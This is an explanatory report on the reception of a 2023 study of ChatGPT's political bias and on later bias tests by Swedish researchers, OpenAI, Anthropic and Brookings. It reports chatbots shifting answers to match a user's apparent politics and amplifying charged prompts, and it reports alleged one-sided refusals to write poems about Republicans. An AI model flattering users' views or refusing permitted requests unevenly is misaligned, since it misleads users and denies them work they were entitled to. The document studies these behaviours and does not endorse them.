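In contrast, a Swedish team found no clear preference for any of the eight parties in Sweden's parliament when it compared their positions with those of six AI models. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) named the 2023 study as an example of questionnaire research that can miss how voters use chatbots. They gave the models 77 kinds of writing task, such as essays and blog posts, on 107 proposals from Sweden's election campaign. Each request was neutral, for or against the proposal, and the models produced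 148,302 texts in total. ChatGPT wrote neutral or ambivalent texts more often than the other models, and Elon Musk's Grok stood out on migration, crime and gender.

Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) states its claim in the title, but the paper also reports that all six models were closest to the centre-left Social Democrats. The differences in distance between parties were not statistically significant once the team corrected for the number of comparisons, and four of the models had such similar profiles that their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Still, failing to find a significant preference does not show that none exists.

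ChatGPT could therefore look strongly left-wing in June and mostly neutral in October. The tasks differed, and a 30-word answer has no room for the objections an essay can include. The standards for what counts as left-wing also differed. The Washington Post treated support for single-payer health care as a left-wing position, as it is in American politics, but in Sweden, where taxes already fund health care for everyone, the same view would be a weak sign of a person's party.

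The Swedish researchers also tested the models without earlier conversations, which can change the answers when they are present. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) found that ChatGPT adjusted its replies to a user's apparent politics, and that when it had no information about a user, its replies most resembled those it gave to left-leaning users. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs* found that hints that the user was conservative shifted models' answers much further than hints that the user was progressive. The answers researchers record as a chatbot's default may therefore depend partly on what kind of user their prompts suggest.

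## How politicians, commentators, companies and researchers used the study

People who complain that AI leans left may be citing the 2023 study, other research with a similar result, or only a chatbot answer they disliked. American politicians have mostly cited such answers, and the few who cited research chose newer tests. The direct responses to the 2023 study came from OpenAI, soon after publication, and from other researchers.

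### Complaints about single answers

In February 2024, nearly six months after the study appeared, a US House subcommittee held a hearing on AI and censorship. Its chairman, the Ohio Republican Jim Jordan, was mainly interested in federal grants for software that detects misinformation. The politics of chatbots came up when another Republican asked Greg Lukianoff, who runs the free-speech group FIRE, for his main concern about AI and censorship on college campuses.

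Lukianoff, who described himself as left-wing, replied that people were building bias into the technology. For example, he said that ChatGPT had refused to write a poem explaining why Jordan was the best politician in the country, according to the transcript of the House Judiciary Committee's *Hearing on the Weaponization of the Federal Government* (2024). FIRE had made the same request for every member of the subcommittee, he said, and ChatGPT had refused only for Republicans.

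Minutes later Stacey Plaskett, the senior Democrat, presented a poem praising Jordan that her staff had got from ChatGPT. By the end of the hearing she had put twelve poems into the record. One was about herself, and the others covered all but one of the subcommittee's Republicans. The technology blog Techdirt also got a poem about Jordan on its first attempt. Its article *Congressional Witness Claims ChatGPT Won’t Write Poems Praising Jim Jordan* called the complaint "a total non issue" and said that bias in screening job applicants or recommending prison sentences deserved more attention.

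Lukianoff had said that the results varied between attempts but consistently favoured Democrats. One successful poem or a screenshot of one refusal cannot settle whether he was right. Testing his claim would require making the request many times for members of both parties and counting the refusals.

Motoki and colleagues had seen the same problem with questionnaires, so they ran theirs 100 times. Nobody at the hearing mentioned their paper. In his written statement, *Greg Lukianoff testimony before the House Judiciary Committee, February 6, 2024*, Lukianoff wrote that bias was "often found baked into existing AI" without citing any study. The paper would have helped him only a little, because it did not measure refusals.

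In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, went further on similar evidence. He sent a letter threatening to investigate OpenAI after ChatGPT ranked Donald Trump lowest among recent presidents on antisemitism. Bailey called the ranking "objectively" wrong and cited Trump's decision to move the American embassy in Israel to Jerusalem. FIRE, Lukianoff's organisation, objected to the letter. Its *Why we shouldn’t let the government hit mute on AI speech* described the letter as one of several attempts by officials to make chatbots' answers fit their own politics.

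### The executive order

On 23 July 2025 Trump signed an executive order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". He said, "The American people do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models," as Axios reported in *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

The order applies to the LLMs that federal agencies buy, and says the government should be "hesitant to regulate" what companies sell to everyone else. Models that agencies buy must be "truth-seeking", which means giving accurate answers and noting uncertainty. They must also show "ideological neutrality", so developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Suppliers can meet the neutrality requirement partly by disclosing documents such as the standing instructions they give their models. A supplier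 that breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem may have to pay for its model's removal.

The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* gives three examples and cites no studies. One model changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Pope and Vikings, when asked for pictures. Another would not produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but produced them for other races. A third model's answer was that a user should not "misgender" somebody even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

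Nothing in the order connects it to the 2023 study, which would have been a poor fit as evidence. The order's three examples all concern race or gender, and two concern images, whereas Motoki and colleagues compared written answers with the views of simulated party supporters. The order's rule for developers also depends on intent, and the researchers could not tell whether anyone at OpenAI had meant to create the lean they reported.

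In December 2025 the White House issued guidance on carrying out the order. *Is Your Chatbot Really 'Woke'?* (Becher, 2025) reports that the guidance gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their buying policies and set up a way for staff to report answers that broke the rules. Enforcement may therefore rest partly on individual chatbot answers, as the complaints in Congress did.

Becher also interviewed engineers who thought the charge of "woke AI" was misconceived. Monika Malik of the telecoms company AT&T called the term "a political frame" with no technical meaning. Chirag Agrawal, a software engineer, argued that retraining a model with raters who share one worldview replaces one bias with another. He said that in internal assessments he had seen, factual accuracy fell by more than 20 percent when models had to treat fringe claims and established science as equally legitimate. Outsiders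 cannot check that figure. Agrawal's argument is also about the remedy, since a developer's attempt to correct a chatbot could make it worse even if it did lean left.

Gizmodo had taken a similar view of OpenAI's motives in its 2023 article on the study, arguing that businesses usually avoid this kind of controversy. The commentators who played down the charge and discussed the study directly, such as the blogger at Pixel Envy, mostly relied on the Princeton critique of its method.

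### Politicians and campaigners who cited newer research

In February 2025, Elon Musk, who by then owned the rival chatbot Grok, responded to research by Motoki. Times of India's *Study says ChatGPT bias is real* (2025) reported his response in its headline on 5 February. The date suggests that he was responding to the authors' second paper, not the 2023 study. The two are easy to confuse because they have the same authors and similar conclusions.

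In April 2026 the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, reported that AI models in general lean centre-left. "AI is persuasive, and it also leans left," its analyst Matthew Burtell said in Fox News' *Researchers discover AI can influence opinions on politics*. He thought the combination might change people's beliefs about policy. The institute wanted companies to disclose how they design their models and test them for bias. Motoki and colleagues had linked the same two claims in 2023. Fox did not mention their study but said that "some researchers" had criticised ChatGPT for skewed answers.

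Fox presented the institute's findings alongside much weaker evidence. Someone had asked Google's Gemini which of the 100 US senators violated its hate speech policy, and it named several Republicans and no Democrats.

Dan Schneider, vice president of the Media Research Center, a conservative group that monitors the press, told Fox News that "research from international scientists" confirmed that chatbots relied disproportionately on left-wing media. He did not say whose research he meant. If he meant the 2023 study, it does not support his claim, because Motoki and colleagues did not examine which news sources ChatGPT used. The Media Research Center had run its own tests, and Fox added another by asking chatbots for the latest news about a Democratic Senate candidate. Fox complained that three of them largely ignored offensive posts the candidate had written on Reddit. A questionnaire like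 the one used in the 2023 study cannot detect how a chatbot selects news.

In June 2026 Representative Morgan Griffith, a Virginia Republican, told a hearing of the Committee on House Administration that OpenAI's chatbot had given left-leaning arguments 80% of the time in a test, and he submitted the Washington Post article that reported this result. According to Citizen Portal's *Mr. Griffith presses witnesses on AI political bias, cites Washington Post study* (2026), an AI-generated summary that garbles some of the names, he also asked whether the politics of the people hired to train the models might explain the result. The Post's test, like the 2023 study, recorded only what chatbots wrote, so it could not establish the cause.

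The hearing was apparently the one on how the Congressional Research Service, which prepares analysis for members of Congress, should use AI. The Committee on House Administration's *Top Takeaways from Full Committee Hearing on the Congressional Research Service* does not mention Griffith's questions. The service's director, Karen Donfried, was more worried about accuracy than politics. Her staff had tested six LLMs on summarising bills, and none had succeeded.

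### OpenAI's replies

OpenAI referred Gizmodo to a February 2023 blog post, in which the company said its guidelines required reviewers, the people who rate a model's answers during training, not to favour any political group. It described biases that emerged anyway as "bugs, not features".

In the quotation, OpenAI denied intending to favour one side, but it neither accepted nor disputed the study's finding. Gizmodo did not report OpenAI objecting that the researchers had tested the wrong model.

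OpenAI responded much more fully to the general charge of bias in October 2025, in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*. It did not name the 2023 study, but it rejected the kind of test the study used. OpenAI argued that the Political Compass and similar questionnaires often rely on multiple-choice questions, cover "only a narrow slice of everyday use" and overlook bias that appears in realistic conversations. The Princeton critics had said much the same in 2023.

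OpenAI instead wrote about 500 prompts on 100 topics, drawn from American party platforms and cultural disputes. Every topic has five versions, from an emotionally charged liberal one to an emotionally charged conservative one. On immigration, the charged liberal version asks why the country is funding "racist border militarization". The neutral version asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, and the charged conservative version complains that the country is "being invaded". An OpenAI model, GPT-5 thinking, then scores each answer from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more bias. It looks for five faults:

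- dismissing the user's political viewpoint, for example by putting the user's words in scare quotes;
- echoing and amplifying the slant of the question;
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own;
- covering one side where several legitimate views exist and the user has not asked for just one;
- declining to discuss a political question without a good reason.

Motoki and colleagues defined bias by which party ChatGPT's answers resembled. OpenAI counts faults in either direction, so a chatbot that encouraged angry liberals and angry conservatives equally would do badly on OpenAI's test without leaning either way. OpenAI also counts it as a fault when a model states a political opinion as its own, which the 2023 study's forced-choice prompt required ChatGPT to do 62 times in a row.

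GPT-5's bias scores were about 30% lower than those of earlier models. The earlier scores were already low on OpenAI's scale, at 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. A 30% cut would take GPT-4o's score to about 0.075. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity scored above zero, so a model's distance from a perfect answer is smaller than its score.

The models did well on neutral and mildly slanted prompts and worse on charged ones. Charged liberal prompts reduced their objectivity more than charged conservative prompts did. This is the closest OpenAI's results come to the lean that Motoki and colleagues reported, although it describes how the models react to a user rather than what they say by default.

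OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in ordinary use show any sign of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political answers could be much higher. If one answer in a hundred were political, for example, the rate could be nearly 1%.

OpenAI used one of its own models as the judge and did not give outsiders a way to repeat the test. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* accepted OpenAI's criticism of questionnaires but complained that the company had given little detail on how it developed the prompts. That detail is especially important when a company tests its own product.

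### Anthropic's comparison of six models

Anthropic published a test a month after OpenAI. Fortune (2025) placed the announcement in the context of the Trump administration's campaign against "woke AI". The campaign mattered particularly to Anthropic because David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, had accused the company of trying to "backdoor woke AI". Becher recounted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Sacks's allegations "inaccurate".

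Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) does not mention the 2023 study either. Anthropic tested models with pairs of requests on the same disputed topic from opposing sides, such as one about Democratic health policy and one about Republican health policy. A model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other gets a low score for even-handedness. Anthropic used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics and had its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade the responses.

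| Model | Even-handedness | Tested with a system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 95% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 66% | Yes |

A system prompt is the instructions a model is given before a conversation begins. Anthropic had recently added instructions to be even-handed to Claude's, and acknowledged that such prompts can make a noticeable difference. The comparison between Claude and GPT-5 is therefore not quite fair, though Gemini came first without a system prompt and Llama came last with one. Using Claude as the judge seems to matter less. On a sample of the same answers, GPT-5's judgments of even-handedness matched Claude's 92% of the time, while human judges in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time.

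Anthropic measured whether a chatbot helps both sides equally. The 2023 study tried to measure how a chatbot leans when asked for its own opinion, and a model could lean left there and still get a perfect score on Anthropic's test. Anthropic conceded that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias".

### How researchers used it

Researchers have tried to improve the 2023 study's method and have also treated the study as a warning. Its own authors kept the regression in their 2025 paper but used real survey respondents. In 2026, the Swedish team named the study as an example of the limits of questionnaires.

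Other researchers continued to use questionnaires without building on the study. In late 2025 Brookings gave seven chatbots the Political Compass and a 16-question Pew Research Center quiz. It took its prompt from a 2024 analysis by David Rozado, used no party personas and did not name the 2023 study. Its findings are therefore separate evidence about chatbots.

Brookings avoided one of the study's faults by opening a new chat for every question. It asked each question three times and kept the most frequent answer. But when a chatbot refused to choose an option, Brookings repeated the instruction up to five times. Most chose one after one or two reminders. The Princeton critics had objected to this kind of pressure in 2023. Brookings admitted that the quizzes were an "imperfect proxy" that oversimplified people's beliefs.

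The mainstream chatbots that answered still leaned left, except that Grok had moved to the right on the Political Compass since Rozado's test. Gemini consistently refused to answer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 often did. Some of Claude's answers included a note that the choice was arbitrary and made because the testers insisted. Anthropic found that the same model refused only 3% of requests in the company's own test. The two results are compatible because a chatbot can decline to give an opinion on abortion and still write an essay for either side.

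Brookings also tested two chatbots from conservative social media companies. Gab's Arya gave conservative answers to almost every question but changed its answer between attempts on 42.5% of the questions. Truth Search, from Trump's platform Truth Social, cited only a few outlets, all conservative, but still scored on the left in both quizzes.

The two quizzes disagreed about Grok. Despite its move to the right on the Political Compass, Pew's quiz classed it as an "establishment liberal".
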